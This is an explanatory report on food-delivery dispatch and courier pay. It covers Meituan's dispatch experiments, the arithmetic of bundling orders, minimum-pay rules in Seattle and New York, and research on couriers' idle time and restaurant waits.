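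Reassignment deals with problems that arise after dispatch. If one of a courier's meals is running late, waiting for it delays her other orders. Every minute, the software checks whether she would do better without one of the orders she has yet to collect. If so, it prompts her to give the order up and offers it to another courier. Either courier can refuse, and couriers can also request a reassignment themselves. In June 2022, couriers declined about 30% of reassignments, and about 1% of all orders ended up with a new courier. If each of those orders gained one minute, the average gain across all orders would be 0.6 seconds, though the minute could matter a good deal to a courier waiting for a late meal.

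The reductions in distance are also small for an individual courier. A 1.20% reduction on an order of about two kilometres is 24 metres. A courier who delivers 40 orders a day would ride about one kilometre less, saving three minutes at 20 kilometres an hour.

These results are in line with the 0.5% to 2% that *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* gives as typical for new ride-hailing dispatch rules. However, the Meituan paper doesn't explain how the company divided orders or areas between the old and new rules, so it is hard to judge how strongly interference affected the results. None of the test results include orders per hour, idle time or pay.

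### The company's comparison of 2019 and 2022

The changes over three years are far larger.

| Measure | Change, 2019 to 2022 |
|---|---|
| Orders delivered per full-time courier per day | +109.63% |
| Courier travel distance per order | −23.77% |
| Time from order to delivery | −20.96% |
| Pickup wait | −16.0% |

If the two distance reductions from the experiments add up in full, they come to about 2.1%, less than a tenth of the 23.77% fall. Meituan would need roughly 25 such improvements, averaging about 1% each, to account for all of it. A team of 30 to 40 people could conceivably have made that many in three years, but the paper reports only two.

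The experiments tested refinements to the new system, so they don't measure the gain from replacing area-level dispatch with citywide dispatch, which may have been the biggest step. Running both systems side by side would have measured that gain, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

Some of the improvement could also have happened without new software. Delivery times were already falling. The average order across China's delivery industry took ten minutes less in 2019 than three years earlier, according to Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020), which attributes the drop partly to algorithms and partly to ever-shorter time limits for couriers.

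Distances also tend to shrink as orders become denser, because the next stop is likely to be closer. If stops are scattered at random, the average distance to the nearest one is inversely proportional to the square root of their density. Meituan's peak-season orders doubled while the number of cities it served rose by 40%, so orders per city rose by about 43%, which would cut the distance by 16%. This simple model covers only the ride between neighbouring stops, but it shows that growth alone could produce a reduction of the same order of magnitude as the one Meituan reports.

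Other changes at the company may have shortened trips too. BestHub, a technology site that summarises engineering methods, describes a pilot in which redrawing delivery zones cut couriers' average distance by 5%.

### How much does order volume explain?

From 2019 to 2022, Meituan's daily orders in peak season doubled to about 60 million, while the number of couriers rose by 32.08%. Because orders grew faster than the workforce, orders per courier rose by about 51% (2 ÷ 1.3208 ≈ 1.51). The reported rise of 109.63% in orders per full-time courier required a further 38% increase on top of that.

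This calculation doesn't prove that growth caused the first 51% and dispatch the other 38%. With worse software, Meituan might have needed more couriers to deliver the same 60 million orders, in which case dispatch would account for part of the 51%. Faster delivery may also have attracted some of the extra orders. *Faster deliveries and smarter order assignments for an on-demand meal delivery platform* (Mao et al., 2025) examines this link between delivery performance and repeat purchases on a Chinese platform. But Meituan was also adding customers, restaurants and cities during a pandemic, and these would have increased orders even under the old software.

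The remaining 38% may have come from full-time couriers working longer hours, taking a larger share of the orders, or gaining experience. The paper doesn't define a full-time courier or report hours worked, so daily output could have doubled without output per hour doubling.

To see what the increase would require, suppose a courier in 2019 logs in for ten hours a day, spends half of that time on trips and makes four deliveries per trip hour. She delivers 20 orders a day. Suppose also that by 2022 her time per order has fallen by 24%, as much as the distance. She now makes about 5.25 deliveries per trip hour, 31% more than before. To deliver 42 orders a day, she also needs eight hours of trip time instead of five. She could get there by spending 80% of a ten-hour day on trips, or 50% of a 16-hour day.

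Even if dispatch caused the entire fall in distance in this example, it would explain only a 31% rise in output. The other 60% increase comes from couriers spending more of the day on trips, which requires more orders or longer hours.

The year 2022 was also unusual because demand surged and couriers were scarce in cities with severe outbreaks, so those still working had plenty of orders. Liang and colleagues write that Meituan relaxed its punctuality targets in these cities and set the software to complete as many orders as possible. According to Meituan's *2022 Annual Report*, the company also recruited more couriers, paid extra subsidies and sent orders across regional boundaries.

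Company totals from slightly later show no rise in annual deliveries per courier. In 2021, more than 5.27 million couriers earned money through Meituan, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times, and the company handled 15.5 billion deliveries, or about 2,940 per courier. In 2023, 7.45 million couriers made 21.9 billion deliveries, according to TechNode's *Meituan paid $11.3 billion to millions of delivery riders in 2023* (2024). Both totals were 41% higher than in 2021, so the average was still about 2,940.

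These counts include anyone who earned money during the year, however briefly, and 2,940 deliveries a year is only about eight a day. Full-time couriers may therefore have become much busier while more people did occasional work. But on average, growth in the workforce accounted for all the extra orders over those two years, as one would expect where it is easy to sign up.

### One cent per order

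Meituan estimates that by 2022 the dispatch system had reduced "costs (associated with payments to couriers)" by $0.64 million a day, or about $0.23 billion a year. Meituan made 17.67 billion deliveries in 2022, or 48.4 million a day, so the estimated saving is about 1.3 cents per order. Dividing by the peak figure of 60 million daily orders gives 1.07 cents.

The annual saving is roughly RMB1.6 billion at about seven yuan to the dollar, or 2% of the RMB80.2 billion in delivery-related costs that Meituan reported for 2022. The company doesn't explain how it calculated the saving or what it assumed costs would have been under the old system.

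The figure is a saving for the platform on payments to couriers, so Meituan paid them less for a given volume of deliveries than it otherwise would have. Each courier did not necessarily earn less. In 2023, couriers received an average of about 52 cents per delivery, according to TechNode. If the whole saving came from lower pay per order, a courier would lose about one cent on each and would need to deliver roughly 2% more orders to earn the same. If better dispatch let her deliver 5% more in the same hours, she would earn more than before.

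The 2024 paper doesn't report couriers' incomes in either year. Taken at face value, 110% more orders at 2% less pay per order would have roughly doubled a full-time courier's daily income, but other parts of pay were changing too. In the Meituan bonus experiment described earlier, Wu and colleagues had a budget of RMB0.2 per order, more than twice the saving attributed to dispatch, so a modest change in bonus policy could outweigh the effect of dispatch on pay.

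### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer publications from Meituan and its rival Ele.me don't show how much of the rise in courier output came from dispatch. Meituan's *2025 Annual Report* describes a mechanism that waits until a meal is ready before dispatching a courier, along with a committee of outside experts that advises on the company's algorithms. It gives no estimate of how either affected output or pay.

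Ele.me and couriers' representatives signed a national agreement in September 2025 on pay, rest and improvements to route planning and dispatch. It covers more than four million couriers, according to Huanqiu's *征集响应万条建议、普惠超400万城市骑士 饿了么签订平台算法和劳动规则协议* (2025), which reports the new rules but no measured effects.

*Partially Observable Learning for Multi-Platform Dispatch Optimization* (2026) tests dispatch methods in a simulator built from eight days of Meituan orders, with a randomly chosen share of couriers active. Researchers can use such a simulator to compare dispatch rules under identical conditions, but not to determine why real couriers delivered more in 2022 than in 2019.

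Meituan has begun to publish incomes for couriers who work regularly. According to the company, average monthly income for "high-frequency" couriers ranged from RMB6,949 to RMB10,201 in the first half of 2025. These couriers take orders on at least 22 days a month, for an average of at least six hours a day. Their hourly pay is unclear because the definition sets only minimum days and hours. A courier earning RMB6,949 a month would make about RMB53 an hour if she worked the minimum of 132 hours, but only about RMB27 if she worked 26 ten-hour days.

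## When does carrying several orders at once raise a courier's pay?

A second order is worth carrying for an individual courier if it pays more than she would otherwise earn in the extra time it takes. But when a platform pairs orders across a whole city, couriers also wait longer between trips, so average pay can fall even if each pair was worth accepting.

### The arithmetic for one courier

In a hypothetical example, a courier waits ten minutes for an offer and then delivers one order in 25 minutes for $7, which comes to $12 an hour. If she instead waits ten minutes and gets two orders that take 35 minutes to deliver together, she spends 45 minutes in all. At $12 an hour she would earn $9 in that time, so the pair raises her hourly pay only if it pays more than $9.

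At $10 for both orders, she makes $13.33 an hour, although she gets $5 per order instead of $7. Lower pay per order therefore doesn't prove that a courier is worse off.

If a second order adds ten minutes to a courier's trip, it raises her hourly pay only when it adds more than she would otherwise earn in that time. On a busy evening with no waiting between trips, single orders earn her $16.80 an hour, so the second order must add more than $2.80. On a slow afternoon with 35-minute waits, single orders earn her only $7 an hour, so anything above $1.17 is a gain.

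A $10 pair also leaves little room for delay. If the trip takes five minutes longer than expected, her pay falls back to $12 an hour, and when the orders come from two restaurants, either meal could be late.

### The arithmetic for the whole market

Now suppose 105 couriers are logged in and customers place 180 orders an hour. If each courier carries one order at a time and completes a delivery every 35 minutes, they deliver exactly 180 orders an hour. The table shows what happens when the platform pairs orders and pays $10 a pair, with the same trip times as before.

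| | All single | Half the orders paired | All paired | All paired, 75 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips per hour | 180 | 135 | 90 | 90 |
| Wait before each trip | 10 min | 18 min | 35 min | 15 min |
| Utilisation | 71% | 61% | 50% | 70% |
| Total pay per hour | $1,260 | $1,080 | $900 | $900 |
| Average pay per logged-in hour | $12.00 | $10.29 | $8.57 | $12.00 |

When every order is paired, average pay falls from $12 to $8.57. The deliveries take 52.5 hours of trip time instead of 75, and no new work fills the time saved. There are also only 90 trips, so a courier waits 35 minutes for each one.

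Couriers can't avoid the loss by refusing pairs. Once the platform pairs half of the orders, a courier earns $9.69 an hour on a single order, including the wait, and $11.25 on a pair. At these prices and trip times, a pair pays more per hour than a single order, however long the wait. Each courier is therefore better off accepting pairs, even though couriers would earn more on average if the platform offered none.

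This result depends on lower pay per order, a fixed number of couriers and fixed demand. Pay per order matters most. If a pair paid $14, the couriers would still share $1,260 an hour and average $12, with more idle time. So a pair that pays between $9 and $14 raises a courier's pay while everyone else carries single orders, but lowers the average once the platform pairs all orders.

Tips reduce the drop in pay, because each customer in a pair can leave one. In New York, apps paid couriers an average of $4.32 per delivery between July 2021 and June 2022, and customers added $4.11 in tips, according to DCWP's *Delivery Worker Study* (2022). If half of the $7 in the example is a tip and the company pays the rest in proportion to trip time, a pair brings $7 in tips and $4.90 from the company. The total is $11.90, so average pay falls to $10.20.

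Pairing orders also reduces what couriers spend on driving. If they drive ten miles per hour of trip time in cars that cost 70 cents a mile to run, pairing every order saves each of them about $1.50 per logged-in hour. That is less than half of the $3.43 they lose when a pair pays $10. E-bike riders would save less because e-bikes cost less to run.

Average pay returns to $12 if 30 of the 105 couriers log off. The 75 who remain earn as much as before, but the other 30 have lost this work. Just as higher pay draws couriers in, lower pay should drive some away, so in the long run batching may reduce the number of couriers online more than it reduces hourly pay. In *Seattle Dasher Regulations and Notice of Rights*, DoorDash warns couriers of the reverse process, in which open access to the app may put more of them online and lengthen their waits.

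Extra demand could also make up the loss. At $10 a pair, the 105 couriers would need 252 orders an hour, 40% more than before, to average $12 each. Each would then deliver 2.4 orders an hour instead of 1.7 for the same pay.

When couriers are scarce, batching produces extra paid deliveries. Suppose 400 orders arrive in an hour. The 105 couriers can deliver at most 252 of them singly and 360 in pairs, so no courier waits for work either way. Couriers earn $16.80 an hour delivering single orders and $17.14 delivering pairs, which is about 2% more money for 43% more orders. Higher pay per pair would raise their share of the benefit.

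### When does pooling pay for the company?

The example assumes a fixed number of orders, but a platform can change that number by raising or lowering the delivery fee. In *Courier Dispatch in On-Demand Delivery*, Chen and Hu (2024) show that changing the fee can reverse the case for carrying several orders at once, which they call pooling.

The basic model has one courier working in a crowded market, such as during rush hour. Orders come at random times from random points in a service area, and customers dislike delay. The company either sends the courier out with one order per trip or collects a batch of consecutive orders for each trip, whichever brings in more revenue.

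If the company has to meet a fixed level of demand, perhaps because it has a growth target, carrying several orders per trip is better once the service area is large enough, because shared trips save the most over long distances. In a small area, one order per trip is better.

If the company can set the fee, the result for a large area reverses, and the company does best by charging a high fee and having couriers serve fewer customers, one at a time. With fewer orders, a batch takes too long to fill. For example, if orders come every two minutes, the first order in a batch of three waits four minutes for the other two. If they come every ten minutes, it waits 20 minutes. Customer impatience further favors single trips here, but it makes no difference when demand is fixed.

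Chen and Hu also extend the model to several couriers, uneven demand and mixed strategies, and find that most of the results hold. But the company in their basic model maximises revenue, so the pooling it finds "optimal" may or may not raise courier pay. The market example with 180 orders resembles their fixed-demand case, in which the company has the most to gain from pooling over long distances and couriers get no extra orders in return.

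A company that pools orders must also decide how long to hold each one. Ma, Ma and Romero (2025) study a rule that tends to hold longer-distance orders back for a later match. If a restaurant is on a straight road with all its customers in the same direction, carrying two orders together saves the length of the shorter trip. Pooling a one-kilometre order therefore saves at most one kilometre, while pooling a five-kilometre order can save up to five if the other order goes at least as far. The paper proves that this rule, which needs no forecast of future orders, does significantly better than always taking the best immediate match.

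The potential savings look large in some computer experiments. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing order bundling and dispatching in online food delivery*, used data from a large Chinese platform to test a method that chooses bundles, couriers and routes together. It saved 1.8 kilometres per order and cut the average delay from 35 minutes to ten. A 35-minute average delay suggests either very scarce couriers or a weak baseline, so a platform that already delivers mostly on time would probably gain much less. Meituan's live tests reduced distance by only about 1%.

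### How do pay rules count overlapping orders?

Legal minimums often depend on trip time, so it matters whether two orders carried during the same minutes count once or twice.

Seattle sets a minimum payment for each "offer", a piece of work that a courier can accept or reject, and one offer may include several orders. If a courier accepts a second offer from the same company while still working on the first, the company owes her the ordinary rate for the overlapping time, not double, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance Questions and Answers* (2025).

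For example, a courier accepts one order at 18:00 and another at 18:10, then delivers the first at 18:25 and the second at 18:35. Each order took 25 minutes, but 15 of those minutes overlap, so the company owes her for 35 minutes, not 50. At the 2026 rate of 47 cents a minute, that is $16.45 instead of $23.50, plus mileage. The guidance limits this rule to offers from one company. By implication, if the orders came from two companies, each would owe the minimum for its own 25 minutes.

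Bundling can also lower the total minimum pay for short trips. According to the city's *App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance* page, companies must pay the greater of two amounts in 2026: 47 cents a minute plus 80 cents a mile, or $5.34 per offer. A one-mile order that takes eight minutes comes to $4.56 by time and distance, so the company must pay $5.34. Two such orders in separate offers, one after the other, cost the company at least $10.68. If it combines them in one offer that takes 11 minutes and covers 1.3 miles, the minimum is $6.21.

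A courier who is already on a trip still has the right to see the details of a new offer and to refuse it without penalty, so she can judge an added order by what it pays for the extra time it takes. When a company combines two orders into one offer, she has to accept or refuse both.

New York also bases its minimum on time. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption Labor Standards for 3P Service Workers* (2022), a trip "may encompass multiple deliveries". A company can pay for all logged-in time or pay a higher rate for trip time only. According to DCWP's *Notice of Rights for NYC Restaurant Delivery Workers*, the minimum in 2026 is $22.13 an hour before tips, which makes the trip-time rate $36.88.

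The next table applies these rates to the 105 couriers and 180 orders, assuming three miles for a single order and four for a pair. It excludes tips and expenses.

| Minimum pay per logged-in hour | All single | All paired |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | $24.26 | $16.84 |
| New York, trip time only | $26.35 | $18.44 |
| New York, all logged-in time | $22.13 | $22.13 |

A minimum that covers only trip time protects a courier's pay during the trip but doesn't protect her from getting fewer trips. In the example, both trip-based minimums, measured per logged-in hour, fall by about 30%, about as much as utilisation does.

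New York's rules would ordinarily stop a company from paying the $18.44, because utilisation in the fully paired market is 50%, below the 53% floor for the trip-time method. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains that this floor is meant to keep couriers from spending too long waiting for offers. Below it, the company would have to pay for all logged-in time, so pairing orders would lower its total minimum bill only if couriers logged fewer hours.

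### Do couriers accept the bundles that platforms suggest?

In *Learning on the Go*, Jiang and Sinchaisri (2025) examined bundling on a retail delivery platform whose workers both shop for and deliver the goods. The data cover about 1.2 million orders that 5,292 workers completed in New York City between November 2022 and October 2023. The work differs from restaurant delivery, but it is a good setting for studying workers' choices because they pick from a list of available orders rather than waiting for an offer.

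The platform's software grouped about 60% of orders into pairs, and workers who accepted a pair had to complete both orders. Workers could also make their own bundles by accepting any number of separate orders. The researchers inferred that a worker had done this when the shopping times for her orders overlapped.

Researchers followed 1,131 new couriers and grouped them by how many orders they completed during the year. Among the 224 most active, who completed at least 129 orders, the share of orders that the platform had paired settled above 50%, while in the less active groups it was typically below 50%. Couriers who completed between 13 and 128 orders bundled a larger share of their orders themselves, peaking at 30% to 40%, compared with a share that settled below 30% in the most active group.

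The data don't establish that experienced workers had learned that the platform's pairs pay better. Workers who carry two orders at once reach 129 sooner, so bundling itself helps put them in the most active group. And when 60% of orders come in pairs, even a worker who chooses from the list at random will complete most of her orders that way. Jiang and Sinchaisri leave open whether bundling helps keep workers on the platform or is only correlated with motivation and skill. They don't measure earnings as an outcome, and they can't see which offers workers rejected.

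Bundling may also take practice. Newcomers' share of on-time deliveries dipped slightly between their first ten orders and their next ten, around when pairs of orders began to appear in the app. It then rose until about the 350th order. The dip might reflect the difficulty of handling two orders or changes in who was still working.

The app also showed recommended orders in a separate tab. Over their first 53 orders, the most active newcomers were much more likely to choose an order if it was on the recommended list, but after that the list had no detectable effect on their choices. Bundles did not carry the "recommended" label, so workers could ignore the list and still take pairs whose pay and distance looked good to them.

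A 2022 study by Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues, cited by Jiang and Sinchaisri, found that food couriers often rejected bundled orders because they were more complex and took more effort. The earlier arithmetic suggests that rejecting a bundle can also make financial sense, since a few extra minutes cancel the gain from a $10 pair.

### Comparing earnings on batched and single trips

Company statements about batching tend to focus on costs and delivery times. DoorDash's engineers, for instance, don't say whether batching's savings on courier costs come from fewer paid minutes or lower pay per order.

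City agencies publish more independent figures, calculated from records that companies must file, but the main averages, such as New York's $4.32 per delivery, combine batched and single trips. Seattle's figures mostly come from weekly or quarterly totals for each company, and they count offers, which can contain more than one order. The city also obtained a one-time sample of individual records to check the companies' data, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle's App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026). If that sample shows how many orders each offer contained, it could be used to compare pay for batched and single trips directly.

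Platforms batch more when couriers are scarce, so batched trips may look well paid partly because they happen at busy times. Comparing trips from the same hour and neighbourhood would help, but would still miss the extra waiting that batching causes for everyone. Seattle's figures show how much waiting can matter. Couriers there averaged $30.12 per hour on a trip, after mileage costs during the trip, but only $15.98 per hour online after wider expenses, both before tips.

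In the market example, a pair of orders pays $17.14 per hour of trip time and a single order pays $16.80. A study that measured only trip time would therefore find that batching pays slightly better, even though pairing every order cuts average pay per logged-in hour by 29%.

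## Why do couriers wait, and can dispatch cut the waiting?

Couriers wait at restaurants because they arrive before the food is ready. They wait between orders because more of them are logged in than the current orders require. Dispatch software can shorten the wait at restaurants by sending couriers later, but unless more orders arrive or some couriers log off, they spend the saved time waiting between orders.

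### At the counter and between orders

Pickup waits vary between platforms. They averaged 4.6 minutes in the DoorDash experiment described earlier. *Market Thickness in Online Food Delivery Platforms*, by Zhao, Papier and Teo, reports an average of 11.6 minutes for Meituan in July 2017. Idle time between orders can take up much more of the day. On one Asian platform, full-time couriers worked ten hours a day and had no order for about half of that time.

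Waiting at the counter also limits a courier's options more than being idle does. While she is idle, she can accept another order, switch to a different app or go home, but at the counter she has already committed to delivering a meal.

The pay schemes described earlier treat the two waits differently.

| Pay scheme | Wait at the restaurant | Wait between orders |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee per order | No extra pay | Unpaid |
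| Pay for trip time | Paid | Unpaid |
| Pay for all logged-in time or an hourly shift | Paid | Paid |

WageIndicator's *Working time in the platform economy* points out that a courier paid a fixed fee per order bears the risk of a slow kitchen, which she can't predict when she accepts the order. Some couriers also receive monthly pay. In 2017, Meituan's in-house couriers received 3,000 yuan a month plus a fee for each order, while its crowdsourced couriers received a higher fee but no monthly pay.

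### Why platforms gain from spare couriers

A platform with many idle couriers usually has one close to the restaurant. If idle couriers are spread randomly across a city, the platform needs four times as many to halve the average distance to the nearest one. That distance is 500 metres with one idle courier per square kilometre and 250 metres with four.

Spare couriers also absorb random bursts of orders. Suppose ten couriers serve an area and a trip takes 20 minutes on average, so they can deliver at most 30 orders an hour. Orders arrive at random, trip lengths vary, and an order that finds all ten couriers busy waits for the next free one. A standard queueing formula gives these averages:

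| Utilisation | Orders per hour | Idle time per courier per hour | Order's wait for a free courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 30 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 80% | 24 | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 90% | 27 | 6 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 95% | 28.5 | 3 minutes | 33 minutes |

Raising couriers' utilisation from 80% to 95% increases deliveries by 19% but makes orders wait eight times as long. At 100%, the queue would keep growing because couriers could never make up the time they lose in quiet moments.

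Larger groups of couriers can stay busier without making orders wait long. With 100 couriers, the average order waits about two minutes for a courier at 95% utilisation, though this rises to about 18 minutes at 99%. However, a platform can't treat all its couriers as one group, because a courier on the far side of the city is too far away to be much use to a restaurant. Cooking time also makes waits less of a problem, since an order that waits for a courier while the kitchen prepares it may not reach the customer any later.

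Suppose an eleventh courier logs in when the area has 27 orders an hour. Customers' average wait for a free courier falls from 13 minutes to four. If couriers earn $8 per delivery, the platform pays the same total, but splitting it among eleven couriers instead of ten cuts their average pay from $21.60 an hour to $19.64.

When couriers are paid per order, the platform benefits from having a spare courier, while the other couriers bear most of the cost. The platform can't add couriers without limit, because some will quit if their earnings fall too far. If it had to pay for all logged-in time, it would have to weigh the shorter wait against the eleventh courier's wages.

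### The unpaid search for the next order

Arora (2024) calls couriers' unpaid idle time "silent labor time", because they often spend it searching for work.

*Unraveling the Implications of Silent Labor Time (SLT) in the Gig Economy* uses records from a food-delivery platform in an Asian city from May 2022 to April 2023. The main analysis covers about 3.5 million orders and 3,913 couriers, nearly all of whom worked full time. The platform assigned couriers one order at a time and paid them by the distance from restaurant to customer, so they earned nothing for riding between orders or for waiting at restaurants, which took about nine minutes per order.

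Couriers rode an average of 2.6 kilometres from one customer to the place where they received their next order. Over a typical day of ten orders, this came to 22 kilometres, or about 27% of all their riding. They earned $32.50 a day, plus $1.30 in tips.

The researchers estimate that each extra kilometre couriers ride in search of work reduces the number of orders in the next hour by 5.4%, speed by 2.7% and earnings by 14.8%. They suggest that couriers who spend energy on this search then save energy by working more slowly.

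It is hard to establish that the riding causes the loss, because couriers may ride further when orders are scarce, and scarcity would reduce their earnings anyway. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a courier's earnings only by changing how far she rides. They chose the average distance that other couriers had ridden after deliveries in the same area, up to the previous day.

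The calculation uses two regressions. The first predicts each courier's riding distance using her colleagues' average, and the second relates that predicted distance to her results in the next hour. Both allow for differences between couriers, dates and delivery areas. When the colleagues' average is a kilometre higher, the courier rides 0.46 kilometres further, so the instrument predicts how far she rides.

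The distance couriers ride to leave an area may also be linked to their earnings in other ways. If restaurants near an area lose business over several months, couriers will ride further to leave it, and anyone who delivers there will also earn less for a while. Allowing for permanent differences between areas doesn't remove this problem. The results held up when the researchers also controlled for how well colleagues did in the hour after their deliveries. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out every such change.

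There are other reasons for caution:

- An ordinary regression on the same data gives a 0.4% fall in orders, a slight increase in speed and a 7% fall in earnings. The two methods agree that earnings and orders fall, but differ greatly on how much.
- The estimated loss of 0.07 orders is worth about 23 cents at the average fee, yet estimated earnings fall by 55 cents. Some of the difference may come from orders that couriers accept within the hour but finish later.
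- Riding a kilometre takes about three minutes, or 5% of an hour. The paper is inconsistent about whether the "next hour" begins before or after this ride. If it begins before, the ride itself could explain most of the fall in orders.
- The researchers did not measure tiredness and could not tell when couriers were resting. Idle time in the next hour did not change significantly.

Among couriers who mostly returned to familiar areas, those who rode more between orders earned about $3.00 an hour, while those who rode less earned about $2.60. The paper still rates the second group as more efficient, because it divides hourly earnings by the kilometres ridden between orders, and their result was 40% higher. That measure favours anyone who rides less. The hourly figures here are rough, worked out by multiplying the paper's measure by those kilometres, and they compare different people. They don't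 prove that riding further raises pay, but they give little support to the idea that couriers should stay put.

The paper also cites a study by Allon, Chen and Moon, which found that relocating raises earnings. That study used a smaller data set and a model that assumes couriers choose where to go to maximize their earnings. There is strong evidence that couriers do a lot of unpaid riding, but fairly weak evidence that a given courier would earn more by doing less of it.

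### Steering idle couriers to likely demand

Couriers' earnings seem to depend on where they move as well as how far. Those who moved to a place with a backlog of unassigned orders earned about $4.10 in the next hour, compared with $3.60 for other moves, but only 29% of moves were to such places. Couriers couldn't see where the backlogs were, and 61% of their moves were to familiar places. One courier said in an interview that he knew which entrance to use for every building in his area. A later revision of *Unraveling the Implications of Silent Labor Time in the Gig Economy* adds that couriers may also value a sense of belonging in familiar places.

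Platforms have better information than couriers do about where orders are likely to appear. In *Real-Time Integrated Dispatching and Idle Fleet Steering with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng and Sharif Azadeh (2025) designed a system that uses demand forecasts to assign orders and move idle couriers. They trained the two parts together because each delivery changes where the courier will next be free. In a simulation of 25 couriers on a two-hour shift, the system made deliveries more efficient and eased local shortages of couriers.

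The simulated couriers received hourly pay, so they lost no pay by moving when told to. A courier paid per order would ride to the suggested place unpaid and might find no work there. If the platform sent too many couriers to the same district, they would also compete with one another for orders.

Another option is to steer customers. *Integrated Fleet and Demand Control for On-Demand Meal Delivery Platforms* describes a system that also changes the order in which the app lists restaurants, which strongly affects what customers choose. In simulations, each courier made more deliveries and spent less time travelling. This could save couriers some unpaid riding, but neither system has live results that show whether it does.

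### Sending couriers later when food is slow

Zhao and colleagues focus on the wait at the restaurant. In their Meituan data, meals took 23 minutes to prepare on average, but the time varied widely. A platform that assigns the nearest courier as soon as an order arrives will often send her long before the food is ready.

Their alternative calculates the latest time at which each nearby courier could leave and still arrive when the food is ready. A courier five minutes away, for instance, must leave five minutes before then. At that moment, the software counts the free couriers close enough to arrive on time. If there are five or fewer, it assigns her the order. Otherwise, it lets her departure time pass, because someone closer can still take the order.

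Delaying assignment can also produce better matches. In the paper's example, assigning two orders immediately takes seven minutes of courier time before pickup, and one courier arrives a minute late. If the platform waits until each courier needs to leave, it can swap the two assignments. The couriers then spend two minutes in total, and both arrive exactly on time.

In practice, the platform doesn't know exactly when food will be ready. The researchers' best prediction model was off by 6.6 minutes on average, and their rule performed best when it assumed that food would be ready slightly earlier than predicted. They tested it in a simulation based on the Meituan records:

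| Dispatch rule | Pickup wait | Pickups on time | Trip time per order | Idle time per order | Courier's net income per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest courier at once | 20.2 min | 99% | 35.6 min | 27.9 min | 11.1 yuan |
| Nearest courier once food is ready | 0 min | 0% | 15.3 min | 34.5 min | 6.0 yuan |
| Zhao and colleagues' rule | 4.9 min | 64% | 20.0 min | 25.4 min | 8.7 yuan |

The new rule cut pickup waits by 58% from the 11.6-minute wait in Meituan's records. It also made more than a third of pickups late, by just under two minutes on average. Delaying dispatch until the food is ready eliminates the pickup wait but makes every pickup late, by two minutes on average. Meituan has since introduced a mechanism of this kind, so its effect on idle time is worth measuring.

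Couriers earn 22% less under the new rule than when the platform sends the nearest courier at once, because pay in the model is 20 yuan per hour of trip time. The new rule removes more than 15 minutes of paid waiting from each order, and paid time falls from 56% to 44% of total time.

With a fixed fee per order, the same times would instead raise hourly income by 40%, because the average time from one order to the next falls from 63.5 minutes to 45.4. But income would rise only if couriers logged about 29% fewer hours to deliver the same orders. If they all stayed logged in, their average income would not change.

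Zhao and colleagues report that their rule increases deliveries by 1.35 per hour, counting only the time couriers spend on trips. They also calculate that the number of couriers on a trip at any moment would fall from 167 to 92. That would help the platform's costs, but the other 75 couriers would have nothing to do unless they got new orders.

The researchers recognised this conflict and tested a version that pays couriers 5 yuan an hour for idle time and releases them once they have been idle for a set period. Shortening that period raised both couriers' income and the platform's costs.

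### A limit on how many couriers wait at the counter

Weng and Yu (2021), in *Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms*, aim to minimise couriers' waits at pickup directly while keeping the delay to customers within a limit. Their mathematical model has one restaurant that cooks orders one at a time. The platform controls how often it sends couriers and stops sending them when a certain number are already waiting.

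When the platform doesn't know how many meals are ready, the average waits are:

meal's extra wait for a courier = ρ^(d+1) ÷ (1 − ρ)

courier's wait for a meal = d − (ρ − ρ^(d+1)) ÷ (1 − ρ)

Here d is the maximum number of couriers waiting, and ρ is the rate at which orders arrive divided by the rate at which the platform sends couriers when it is below that maximum. Waits are in multiples of the average time between orders. If an order arrives every five minutes and ρ is two-thirds, the formulas give:

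| Maximum couriers waiting | Meal's extra wait | Courier's wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 minutes | 0 minutes |
| 3 | 3 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 8 | 23 seconds | 30 minutes |

To keep meals from waiting half a minute or more, the platform has to have several couriers waiting at the counter. Weng and Yu's algorithm finds the lowest cap on the number of couriers that still satisfies customers, then sends couriers as slowly as the permitted delay allows. In their numerical examples, all the settings met the customers' limit, but couriers waited up to four times as long under some settings as under the best one.

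Weng and Yu prove that when customers tolerate little delay, the platform can't bring both customers' and couriers' waits close to zero without access to more couriers. But if the restaurant tells the platform how many finished meals are waiting, the platform can shorten customers' waits without lengthening couriers' waits. In one example, this halved customers' wait.

These results come from theory and calculations, not a live test. In the model, couriers arrive the moment the platform calls them, and the model leaves out what they do before that. Calling a courier ten minutes later cuts her wait at the counter by ten minutes, but she may spend that time waiting somewhere else.

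### When a shorter wait becomes another order

Suppose 60 couriers are logged in and each order takes 25 minutes of trip time, including a five-minute wait at the restaurant. Now suppose better dispatch cuts that wait to one minute.

If 120 orders arrive in an hour, couriers deliver all of them with either the longer or the shorter wait. Each courier still makes two deliveries, and the shorter wait raises idle time from five minutes per order to nine. If 180 orders arrive, couriers can't deliver them all. They deliver 144 with the longer wait and 171, or 19% more, with the shorter one.

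The effect on pay depends on how the courier is paid. In the quiet hour, a courier with a fixed fee per order earns the same as before and can use the extra idle minutes to work for another app. A courier who gets $16 per hour of trip time loses $2.13, because four minutes of each trip are no longer paid. In the busy hour, the courier with a fixed fee earns 19% more. The courier paid for trip time gains only the extra tips, since she is on a trip for the whole hour both before and after the change.

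Most days have both busy and quiet hours, so shorter pickup waits should help most at lunch and dinner. But in DoorDash's live test, Wu and colleagues found that pickup waits fell by less than a second per delivery, too little to make much difference at any time of day.

A platform that pays couriers only per order has little reason to reduce idle time by limiting their logged-in hours. New York's minimum pay rate gave companies a reason to do so, and couriers' on-call hours there fell after it took effect.

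## What happened to idle time and pay when Seattle and New York set pay floors?

Couriers' idle time rose in Seattle and fell by about three-quarters in New York. Seattle's most active drivers earned more per order but delivered fewer orders, so their monthly earnings didn't change. In New York, average hourly earnings more than doubled, but the apps began to limit who could log in.

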